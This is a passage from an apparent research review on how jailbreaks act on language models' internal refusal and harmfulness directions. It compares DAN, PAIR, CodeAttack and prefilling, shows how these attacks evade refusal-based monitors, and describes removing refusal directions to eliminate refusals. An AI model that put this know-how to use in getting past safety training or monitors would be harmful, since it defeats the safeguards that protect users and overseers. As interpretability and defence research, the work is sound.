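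To test how much of the transfer harmfulness suppression explains, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and steered with the residual. If the vectors stop other attacks only because they oppose harmfulness, the residual vectors should do no better than random ones. In Vicuna 13B, replacing the full vectors with the residual ones raised the attack success rate from 2% to 48%, most of the way to the random vector's 66%. In MPT the rate rose only from 5% to 7%, so MPT's vectors must share something else that stops the attacks. Ball and colleagues conclude that harmfulness suppression is central in almost all the models but is not the only component.

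The averages again hide large differences between types. In Vicuna 13B, the residual vector from a set of rules about punctuation and word length still cut the success rate to 10%, while the one from a prompt with JSON examples left it at 71%. In Qwen, the same two vectors left success rates of 3% and 26%, and one of the Wikipedia vectors left 85%, which is worse than random. The vectors' effects therefore depend on the harmfulness direction to very different degrees.

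Removing the harmfulness component also barely reduced the cosine similarities between the vectors. In Vicuna and Qwen, then, most of the similarity does not come from the component that accounts for much of the vectors' effect. A high cosine similarity between two jailbreak vectors is weak evidence that the attacks share a cause, because the similarity could come from parts of the vectors that have little effect on refusal.

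The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal also doesn't track how well an attack works. The two attack types that reduced the signal most both hid the request among harmless writing tasks, but one of them, which asks for poems, succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, the evil confidant persona reduced the signal much less but succeeded on 96%. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the harm in such cases and still fail to refuse, perhaps because following the persona's instructions takes priority. The link could also be weak because the model stops refusing once the signal falls below a threshold, after which lowering it further makes no difference. A threshold doesn't easily explain why an attack with a large average drop would fail so often, but the averages cover only successful prompts, so they don't show what happened in the failures.

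Two measurement problems limit the residual test. Ball and colleagues note that harmfulness may occupy more than one direction, in which case some of it would remain in the residual vectors and the test would understate its role. They also measured harmfulness at the end-of-instruction marker, where Arditi and colleagues had found the decision to refuse, so what looks like reduced harmfulness might be reduced refusal. An alternative direction, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt, gave similar but mostly weaker results.

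### Why a shared fix does not prove a shared cause

Most jailbreak vectors oppose the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one strengthens the harmfulness signal. This could restore refusal regardless of how the attack had prevented it. Ball and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions by adding the harmfulness direction. Vicuna 13B, for example, declined to suggest online communities for gardeners.

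In the 2024 version of the paper, subtracting the jailbreak vectors did not make Vicuna 13B refuse harmless questions. This shows that the steering does not simply force a refusal every time, but it doesn't show that the jailbreaks share a cause, because one vector could stop attacks with different causes without making the model refuse harmless questions. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is above 5. A cipher hides the harm and leaves the signal at 1, while a persona leaves the harm visible but weakens its effect, leaving the signal at 3. If subtracting a vector adds 4.5 to the signal, the two attacks rise to 5.5 and 7.5, and the model refuses both. A harmless question that starts at 0 reaches only 4.5, so the model still answers it.

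Yu and colleagues' experiment avoids part of this problem, because they restored the signal only to its usual level for harmful requests. But that level may be enough to produce a refusal by itself. Treating a harmless request in the same way would raise its projection by about the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. This is almost the same as adding the refusal direction, which made Arditi and colleagues' models refuse even requests about yoga. The experiment does rule out the possibility that any of the four attacks worked only by breaking the link between the refusal signal and the answer. Such an attack should have kept working after the restoration, and none did to any great extent. All four seem to leave that link intact, but they could have lowered the signal in different ways.

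MPT is the hardest case for this objection. Its jailbreak vectors did not clearly oppose the harmfulness direction, and they still transferred after Ball and colleagues removed it, so something else in them restored refusal. This other component may be part of a mechanism the attacks share, or it may be another way of triggering refusal from outside, since steering can affect safety for reasons unrelated to how jailbreaks work. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors in general change jailbreak success by interfering with refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering models towards sycophancy raised attack success by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The parts of the steering vectors that weakened safety also overlapped between different behaviours, with cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84,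 but this does not show that sycophancy and jailbreaks are the same thing.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful intervention can be misleading, even with a random control. Wang and Veitch repeated an experiment that had made a language model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because probes could detect truthfulness in them. The same kind of edit had much less effect at randomly chosen heads, which seemed to confirm that the 16 were special. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones. They also tried 24 single heads at random, and five were just as effective.

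Wang and Veitch's work shows that beating a random vector is a weak test, although the comparison with jailbreak vectors isn't exact. They studied truthfulness and optimised their edits, whereas Ball and colleagues used simple averages. A stronger test would use vectors that produce refusal equally well but have no connection to jailbreaks. If those vectors also stopped every attack, we would learn little about the attacks themselves from the transfer between jailbreak types.

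### Which attacks the comparison leaves out

Most of the attacks that Ball and colleagues tested also used text that a model can easily read. They excluded Base64 and ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, along with jailbreaks that need several turns of conversation or a special system prompt. They included two attacks that disguise the spelling of a request, but each worked on fewer than 20% of requests in every model, so neither supplied a vector. None of Yu and colleagues' four attacks used a cipher either.

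The comparison did include some attacks that Wei and colleagues would classify as mismatched generalisation, such as splitting a request into pieces for the model to reassemble, and vectors from other jailbreak types stopped them. The encodings are a more demanding test, because a model might never detect the harm in an encoded request. Ball and colleagues also left out many-shot jailbreaks, which they say may work through distinctly different processes.

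## Attacks that leave the refusal or the harmfulness signal high

The drop in harmfulness that Ball and colleagues measured at the end of the user's turn might have been a drop in refusal. In the 2024 version of their paper, they also tracked the signal through individual prompts in Vicuna 13B. In a plain harmful request, it started very low and rose quickly towards the end. It ended much lower in the jailbreak examples than in the plain request. Researchers have to measure harmfulness and refusal separately to find out which signal fell.

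### Separating harmfulness from refusal

In most prompts the harmfulness and refusal signals go together, because a safety-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues studied cases where a model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. None of these requests contained a jailbreak. For comparison, they formed two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests the model refused and one from harmless requests it answered.

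Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests the model answered lay near the harmful cluster at the last token of the request, as expected if activations there reflect harmfulness. At the last template token, the same requests lay near the harmless cluster, as expected if activations there reflect refusal, because the model answered the harmless requests too. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite at both positions, which fits the same account.

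To compare more tokens, Zhao and colleagues scored each activation $x$ by how much closer it was to one cluster than to the other, where $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ stand for the two clusters:

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Suppose the model answers a harmful request. At the request's last token, its cosine similarity is 0.7 with harmful requests and 0.5 with harmless ones, so its score is 0.2 and it resembles a harmful request. At the last template token, the similarity is 0.4 with refused requests and 0.6 with answered ones, so its score is −0.2 and it resembles an answered request. Zhao and colleagues computed such scores at every template token and at several tokens just before the template. The scores at the request's last token were the only ones that sorted both answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests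 by harmfulness in every model.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of how single words affect refusal, independently supports the refusal half of this account. It compares prompts containing an added harmful word with the same prompts containing a neutral one. At the added word's own token, 70–88% of the difference in activation was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted whether the model would refuse (correlation of about 0.2). At the last two template tokens, a component common to all the harmful words predicted refusal much better (correlation of 0.65).

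The clusters alone don't show what the template tokens represent. Zhao and colleagues point out that these tokens might also reflect the model's assessment of harmfulness, which can be wrong. The model would then answer some harmful requests because it misclassified them as harmless, and the activations would group both by whether the model answered and by assessed harmfulness.

### The reply-inversion test

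Zhao and colleagues used steering to decide between these readings. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, according to their conference slides. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone what each direction represents.

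They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This inverts the usual link between harm and refusal, since a harmful request now calls for an agreeable word. The slides give one example of each kind:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
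| Make a cake | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly". A direction that only pushed the model towards words of refusal could not have done this, so the result is good evidence that the direction affects how the model assesses the request.

The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding it leaves the assessment unchanged, because the answer about the cake stayed at "No". But the direction also favours words like "No", so the answer would have stayed the same even if the assessment had changed. The bomb example is more informative because adding the refusal direction turned "Certainly" into "No", the opposite of what a harmfulness signal should do.

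One reader of their online summary questioned whether this counts as refusal, since a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has answered the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to. The reader thought this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the "refusal rate" in this test was the share of "No" answers, and that they had named the direction for its effect. It makes the model produce words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context. They accepted that this may be shallower than deciding to decline. Without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

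A high refusal signal may therefore show only that the model is more likely to produce certain words, not that it will withhold an answer. This distinction matters for any attack that succeeds while the signal is high.

### Harmfulness under different jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues measured which cluster jailbreak prompts resembled at each of the two tokens. They call the results belief scores, though each score measures only closeness to one cluster or the other. Refusal scores were negative for jailbreaks overall, which agrees with the unified view, but harmfulness scores remained high for some categories. In those cases, the model seemed to represent the prompts as harmful without moving towards refusal.

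They then used the harmfulness score as a detector, called Latent Guard, and tested it on successful jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. On Qwen2, it classified 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. The harmfulness score at the end of the request was therefore still high for three quarters of these prompts, even though the jailbreaks had worked. It was low for the rest, so the signature varied even within one attack type on one model.

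The refusal and harmfulness signals also diverge under fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' harmfulness signal hardly changed. The training mainly changed how the models used that signal.

In the slides, Zhao and colleagues conclude that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful but do not refuse them. In the paper, they limit this claim to certain jailbreaks, which fits the scores better. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. A single harmfulness direction averaged over many topics could therefore give a low reading for a request that the model represents as harmful.

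### Three attacks on one plane

Chua and colleagues used the same two tokens in their HARC paper to compare three attacks: the DAN persona, PAIR's rewritten requests and CodeAttack. They computed the refusal and harmfulness directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge from about layer 20. The main plot uses layer 27, where they are nearly perpendicular and a prompt can easily activate one without the other.

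The plot shows each successful jailbreak with harmfulness on the horizontal axis and refusal on the vertical. Plain harmful requests are at the upper right and harmless ones near the origin. DAN is at the lower right, PAIR at the upper left, and CodeAttack close to the harmless prompts. The coordinates below are invented to match this description. The last three columns show which prompts a monitor would flag if it used a threshold of 4 on the refusal signal, on the harmfulness signal, or on either.

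| Prompt | Harmfulness | Refusal | Refusal monitor | Harmfulness monitor | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 8 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| DAN | 7 | 1 | – | Flagged | Flagged |
| PAIR | −3 | 6 | Flagged | – | Flagged |
| CodeAttack | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |

DAN and CodeAttack have refusal signals of 1 and 0, so the refusal monitor detects neither attack and barely distinguishes them. Their harmfulness signals differ by 6 points. Adding the harmfulness measurement makes DAN detectable, but CodeAttack still looks like a harmless request.

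Some defences treat an unusually low refusal signal as a sign of a jailbreak. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) starts from the expectation that successful jailbreaks align less with the refusal direction, and passes the cosine similarity with that direction at each layer to a detector of unusual prompts. If PAIR's refusal signal stays within the normal range for harmful requests, such a detector could mistake a PAIR prompt for a request that the model is about to refuse.

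Chua and colleagues did not alter either signal while the untrained model processed the attacks, so the three positions on the plane show only that the attacks differ in signature. The low reading for CodeAttack may mean either that the model fails to detect harm in code or that it detects the harm along a direction that ordinary English requests don't reveal. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions. Harmless requests in the same code templates would provide a further check, as harmless role-play requests did in Chowdhury and colleagues' study.

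The results for Qwen-2.5 7B only partly match those for Llama. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high values on both axes of the plane, with DAN closer to the plain harmful requests. On Llama, each of them had suppressed one of the two signals. In a separate layer-by-layer analysis, PAIR's harmfulness signal was negative on Qwen too. That analysis uses cosine similarity while the plane shows differences in projection, which may explain some of the conflict, but PAIR's signature on Qwen remains unclear.

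Chua and colleagues also examined the directions in Mistral 7B, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, but compared attacks only on Llama and Qwen. At the prompt, harmfulness and refusal were most cleanly separated in Llama and Gemma, so the plane may be less informative in the other models.

### Signals during the answer

A model that misses the harm in a prompt might still detect it in its own answer. To test this, Chua and colleagues built two more directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the answer. With $\bar{h}$ as the mean activation for each kind of answer, and before scaling to length 1, the directions are:

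$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

Because the models normally refused the harmful requests, Chua and colleagues obtained harmful answers by removing the prompt's refusal direction while the model ran.

During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, the refusal and harmfulness signals were both strong in the answer, close to their levels for plain harmful requests. Under CodeAttack, both signals were moderate, weaker than under DAN and PAIR but still distinct from those in harmless answers. The model thus seems to detect the harm in a PAIR answer even though the harmfulness signal was negative at the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal recovers too late, after the prompt has committed the model to answering.

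The size of this recovery is uncertain because the plot shows each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked. This makes sense if attacks reveal harm at different points in the answer, but it also favours high readings. The layer-by-layer averages for CodeAttack look weaker, with a refusal signal that was negative in Llama's late layers and near zero in Qwen.

The way they obtained the harmful answers may also affect the refusal direction. If they recorded activations with the prompt's refusal direction removed, subtracting those activations from the ones for refusals would partly reintroduce that direction. Any answer from the unmodified model could then appear to regain refusal simply because its refusal direction was never removed. Running the finished text through the unmodified model would avoid this. The artefact could not explain the whole result, since CodeAttack also ran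 on the unmodified model and regained much less refusal.

On Qwen, the recovery of harmfulness and the recovery of refusal are not independent either, because the two answer directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 on Llama. A movement of 10 units along Qwen's harmfulness direction alone would also be a movement of 6.9 units along its refusal direction.

### Whether PAIR really leaves refusal high

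Of the attacks, PAIR most directly challenges the unified view because it appears to succeed without suppressing refusal. Chua and colleagues write in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. Elsewhere they write that attacks suppress it in the prompt, the answer or both. Their plot for Llama supports neither statement for PAIR, because the refusal signal is active in both the prompt and the answer. The abstract's claim that attacks suppress *either* harmfulness or refusal is closer to the plotted result.

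The finding also seems to conflict with the work of Yu and colleagues, in which successful PAIR prompts moved activations away from the refusal direction, including on the closely related Llama-3 8B. Both results can hold, because a signal can fall and still be high. In the invented coordinates above, PAIR lowers refusal from 8 for the plain request to 6, which is still far above the value for a harmless request. If the threshold for refusal is 7, PAIR works by suppressing refusal, though less than DAN does. If the threshold is 5, the signal is still high enough for the model to refuse, so something else must explain why it answers.

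Researchers could distinguish these cases by comparing PAIR prompts with plain requests that have the same refusal signal. If the model refuses the plain requests but answers the PAIR prompts, the signal does not explain the difference. Comparing failed and successful PAIR attempts would also help, but the plane shows only successful ones. If both had equally high refusal signals, the signal would not explain why some rewrites work.

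Alternatively, some of the successes may have been refusals or partial answers. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5. PAIR's reported success rate of 0.47 on the untrained Llama is a rescaled average of these ratings, equivalent to about 2.9 out of 5. A rating of 3 means the model engaged with the request without fully meeting its harmful aim. The average could come from a mixture of full answers and refusals, or from many partial answers. Partial answers might well carry a high refusal signal.

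Automatic judges can also misclassify refusals as answers. In a check by Chang and colleagues on nearly 400 responses to jailbreak prompts, the judge WildGuard labeled 55% as non-refusals, while human annotators labeled 30% that way. Chua and colleagues used a different judge with different instructions, so that error rate doesn't apply to their results. But refusals miscounted as answers would produce the pattern they report for PAIR, and reading a sample of the responses counted as answers would show whether this happened.

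The choice of layer raises another doubt, because a direction can be easy to read late in the model but have little influence on the answer. Chua and colleagues chose layer 27 because the directions were well separated there, whereas Arditi and colleagues selected their refusal direction by its effect on behaviour. Chua and colleagues report that the attack signatures hold across a range of layers, but for PAIR they describe this in detail only for harmfulness.

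### Whether PAIR really hides the harm

PAIR's low harmfulness signal is also hard to interpret. Chua and colleagues propose that the rewritten request resembles educational or safety-related text, so the model treats it as less harmful than an ordinary harmless prompt. But if the rewriting had simply made the request harmless, the refusal signal should have fallen too, so a change in the request's meaning cannot easily explain both signals.

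The measurement method may partly explain PAIR's negative harmfulness signal. The signal comes from the last token of the request, which a rewrite can change from, say, the name of a weapon to a question mark. PAIR's negative signal was strongest at both ends of the model, including layers 0 to 4. The model has done very little processing by then, so a strong effect in those layers probably reflects the final token or its immediate surroundings more than an assessment of the whole request. *Which Words a Model Fears* found word-specific differences that show how much a token's identity can dominate its activation. This explanation applies less to the middle layers, where PAIR's harmfulness signal was also negative.

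Differences in wording can lower a harmfulness reading even without a jailbreak. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a probe on harmful requests from AdvBench, the same collection that Chua and colleagues used for their directions. The probe gave AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97 and differently worded unsafe requests only 0.49, though it still separated the latter from safe requests with alarming words, which scored 0.21. Kwon's probe read a different token in a smaller model than Chua and colleagues used, but the gap shows that a fluent rewrite could score low partly because its wording differs from AdvBench's.

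A fairer test would compare PAIR's harmful rewrites with harmless requests that its attacker model had rewritten in the same style, measuring both at the same final token. If the harmful rewrites still had no stronger harmfulness signal than the harmless ones, the case for concealment would be much stronger. If their signal was stronger, PAIR would look more like DAN, which leaves the signal in place.

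Rewriting a request does not always hide its harm. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion prompts are fluent rewrites, like PAIR prompts, but Latent Guard classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that succeeded on Qwen2 as harmful. The difference from the PAIR results could come from the model, the detector's reference prompts or the attacks themselves.

### How an attack can succeed with both signals intact

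Prefilling is the clearest example of an attack that succeeds without suppressing the refusal or harmfulness signal. An attacker who controls the start of the assistant's turn forces the answer to begin with a short phrase of agreement. This is not strictly a jailbreak prompt, because the user's request stays the same, but it isolates one way a model can answer despite strong signals in the prompt. A token's activations cannot reflect later text, so the added words cannot change signals the model has already computed at the request or the template.

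Kwon tested this on four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, prefilling cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, and 94% of the non-refusals contained coherent harmful content. The requests that the model now answered averaged 0.975 on the harm probe, about the same as refused requests (0.966) and far above harmless ones (0.055). In the other models, answered requests averaged between 0.91 and 0.98. The effect also appeared in Phi-3-medium 14B, where refusals fell from 100% to 15%.

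Kwon describes the probe as detecting harm, but it uses the last token before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Three of the four models refused nearly all the plain harmful requests, so in those models the probe could have learned either property. SmolLM2 refused only 63% of them, yet the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so in that model at least, the probe must detect more than refusal. Prefilling does not change the signal at all, whichever property the probe detects.

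The prompt's signal still seems to matter when the attack is weaker. When Kwon used a weakened prefill, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The probe's score predicted which requests it would refuse, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The sample is small, but the result suggests that the prompt's signal competes with the pull of the opening phrase.

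Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is stronger than its pull towards answering. A plain request produces a refusal signal of 8 and a pull of 5, so the model refuses. An attack could succeed by lowering the refusal signal to 4, or by leaving it at 8 and raising the pull to 10. Both attacks would produce an answer, but a monitor of the refusal projection would detect only the first.

Prefilling appears to work through ordinary text continuation. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefilled words, harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, even in a base model without safety training. Blocking a similar amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. An opening phrase can therefore produce a harmful continuation without disabling any safety-specific mechanism.

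PAIR might succeed in a related way, by making an answer seem like the natural continuation while the model still leans towards refusing. This would explain the high refusal signal even if the measurement is correct. But a PAIR prompt doesn't control the first words of the answer, so Kwon's result shows only that an attack can succeed this way. To test whether PAIR does, researchers would have to measure what makes the model more likely to answer as well as what makes it more likely to refuse.

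### Other attacks and the refusal signal

Most other measurements show the refusal signal falling. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that cosine similarity to the refusal direction declines markedly under adversarial prompts. Coalson and Hong measured a decline in most cases but not all. *PrisonBreak* (2024) describes an attack outside the families considered here, which changes a few bits of a model's weights and does not work by controlling the refusal direction.

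None of these results reproduces the low harmfulness signal and high refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found for PAIR. The evidence for DAN is firmer because Zhao and colleagues independently found jailbreaks that reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal high. However, the two studies agree only on this general pattern, not on results for the same persona prompts and model.

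Even an attack that clearly lowers the refusal signal may also change activations in other ways. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 10,000 optimised suffixes per model to find out why some work on requests other than the one they were made for. Suffixes that transferred tended to push activations against the refusal direction and also shifted them at right angles to it. A projection onto the refusal direction measures only the first movement. If refusal occupies more than one direction, some of the movement at right angles could weaken refusal too.

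## What changes if refusal has more than one direction

PAIR might lower a part of refusal that nobody measured, in which case it would work much as DAN does. This is the main objection to treating PAIR's high refusal signal on Llama-3.1 8B as a sign of a separate mechanism.

The objection is plausible because different methods of finding the refusal direction can give quite different vectors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares six candidates in Qwen3 1.7B. They form two groups, with cosine similarities of 0.33 to 0.64 within a group and 0.09 to 0.27 between groups. One candidate, a probe, recognised refusals as well as any other but had the least effect on behaviour. The refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ends, so safety refusals may differ.

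### Concept cones

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by subtracting average activations. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead search for a vector that controls refusal. They start from a random vector $r$ and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

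The first penalty is high if the model still refuses harmful requests after $r$ is removed. The second is high if the model still answers harmless requests after $r$ is added, and the third is high if removing $r$ changes the answers to harmless requests. The table gives attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, when one direction is removed.

| Model | No change | Subtraction direction removed | Optimised direction removed |
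|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.4% | 53.1% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.4% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1% | 69.2% | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4.9% | 76.2% | 75.7% |

The optimised directions removed refusal about equally well, with less damage to scores on TruthfulQA. Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for several perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that any mixture of them with non-negative weights would work too. These mixtures form what they call a concept cone:

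$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i : \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. Every direction in it mediates refusal, meaning that removing any one direction alone suppresses refusal and adding it alone causes refusal.

The researchers tested each cone by choosing 256 directions from it at random and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but more directions failed as the number of dimensions rose. Results declined faster in the smaller Qwen models, and Gemma 2 2B got much worse at five dimensions, so four may be its limit.

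A model can have a cone of refusal directions without having several separate causes of refusal. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the model refuses whenever their sum is above 5. A harmful request at (4, 4) has a sum of 8, so the model refuses it. Setting either number to 0 leaves a sum of 4, and removing the diagonal direction between the two axes leaves a sum of 0, so the model answers in all three cases. Adding 6 along any direction between the axes makes the model refuse a harmless request at (0, 0). These directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum.

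### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions might seem to be independent by definition. If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles and have length 1, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its projection onto $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (v \cdot x)\,v\big) = r \cdot x$$

But this holds only at the point of removal. Later layers process the altered activation, so they may write more or less along $r$. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the one found by subtraction, and removing either weakened the other in later layers.

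Right angles are also weak evidence because two directions chosen independently in a space of 3,584 dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, as *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) points out.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, representational independence. Two directions have it if removing one never changes how strongly the other appears, at any layer $l$ under consideration. Writing $x_{-v}$ for the activation when $v$ is removed throughout the model:

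$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x_{-v}^{(l)}, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x_{-r}^{(l)}, v)$$

They added a penalty for violating these equations in the first 90% of layers, and found several directions that nearly satisfied them and still affected refusal. Each new direction tended to work less well than the previous ones, though better than a random vector. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made more attacks succeed, and removing four worked better than removing the subtraction direction. Removing several subtraction directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

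Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results are good evidence for separate contributions to refusal, but those contributions could still be combined into one decision, or merge in the last tenth of the layers, which the penalty did not cover. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that optimising all the directions towards the same target answers may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

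A text attack can suppress at least one of these directions. When Wollschläger and colleagues optimised suffixes both to make the model agree and to suppress the first independent direction, the signal along that direction fell and 36% of the attacks succeeded. This gives the objection some experimental support, but the suffixes may also have lowered the signal along the usual refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that an attack can succeed through the independent direction alone.

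### Directions learned in safety training

Wollschläger and colleagues' directions have no obvious meanings. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found some that seem to correspond to particular styles of jailbreak. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on jailbreaks from several families, mixed with harmless requests, and compared its activations before and after. With $x$ as an activation before training and $x'$ as the same activation afterwards, they fitted the linear map that best predicts one from the other:

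$$x' \approx Wx + b$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$. Singular value decomposition splits the difference, $W - I$, into perpendicular components ordered by size. L14-C2, for example, is the second-largest component at layer 14. The researchers then traced each component back to the words that activate it and measured its contribution to L25-C1, the largest component at layer 25, which largely controls refusal in the fine-tuned model.

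| Component | What activates it | Contribution to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---:|
| L14-C1 | Harmful subject matter | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | Hypothetical or fictional framing | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | Mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play jailbreaks | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | An imagined scenario with a cheerful opening for the reply | 0.086 |

Hypothetical framing seems to work against refusal, while the signs of role play that the model learned to recognise promote it. The evidence for these two components comes from tracing their contributions, which is weaker than evidence from removing them.

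When Pan and colleagues removed L14-C6, whose pattern is typical of PAIR, the fine-tuned model lost its ability to refuse PAIR prompts but still resisted the other attacks. Removing L25-C1 eliminated refusal altogether. Removing most of the smaller components together also reduced refusals, but it pushed the projection onto the dominant component away from its value for harmless requests. A monitor that checked whether jailbroken prompts looked more harmless along that component would have missed the change.

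L14-C6 affects PAIR and little else, so it looks like the unmeasured part of refusal that the objection depends on. But it probably can't explain why PAIR works on the original model, because it describes what the model learned from training on jailbreaks that included PAIR. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised training also used safe or unsafe labels as its targets, so the components may have as much to do with classifying prompts as with declining to answer them.

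### How the number varies between models

The need for several directions is clearest in some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a non-linear classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and extracted the directions along which its output changed fastest. He then removed one, three or five of them from Qwen3 models and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to plain requests.

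| Model | No change | Subtraction direction | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on the 8B and 14B models, so the gains do not come from general damage. The first direction still mattered most, because removing the others without it was much less effective. In the 8B model, adding the second direction caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and adding the third, fourth or fifth did almost nothing. These later directions therefore lack one of the two properties that define a concept cone. Winninger thinks the study's main weakness is how it measured refusal. His two automatic judges agreed on 84% of answers.

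He extracted the directions at the end of the prompt, although a reasoning model may settle on a refusal later. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a 2026 paper on distributed refusal, tested directions from both points in GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the end-of-prompt direction reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing one from the last token of the chain of thought reversed none. Removing a direction averaged over the whole chain eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the answers incoherent. A refusal projection at the template tokens may therefore be a poor measure of how such a model decides whether to refuse.

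One direction is often enough to control refusal in ordinary chat models. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested spaces of one to five dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. A single direction could cause or suppress safety refusals about as well as a larger space, although several different directions worked. Removing that direction had little effect when a prompt told the model to refuse every request, and even five dimensions chosen for that kind of refusal did not control it reliably. The number of directions needed therefore depends on why the model is refusing. *Minionese* (2026) also finds that safety refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages, and attributes the worst failures to the model losing the harmfulness signal before refusal.

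Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found support both for the view that refusal has one direction and for the view that it has several. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The effects of removing them differed more. In Gemma-2 9B, removing the direction for any single kind reversed at most 14% of refusals of harmful prompts, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. A direction can therefore miss much of refusal because of the prompts used to compute it, even when another single direction captures most of it.

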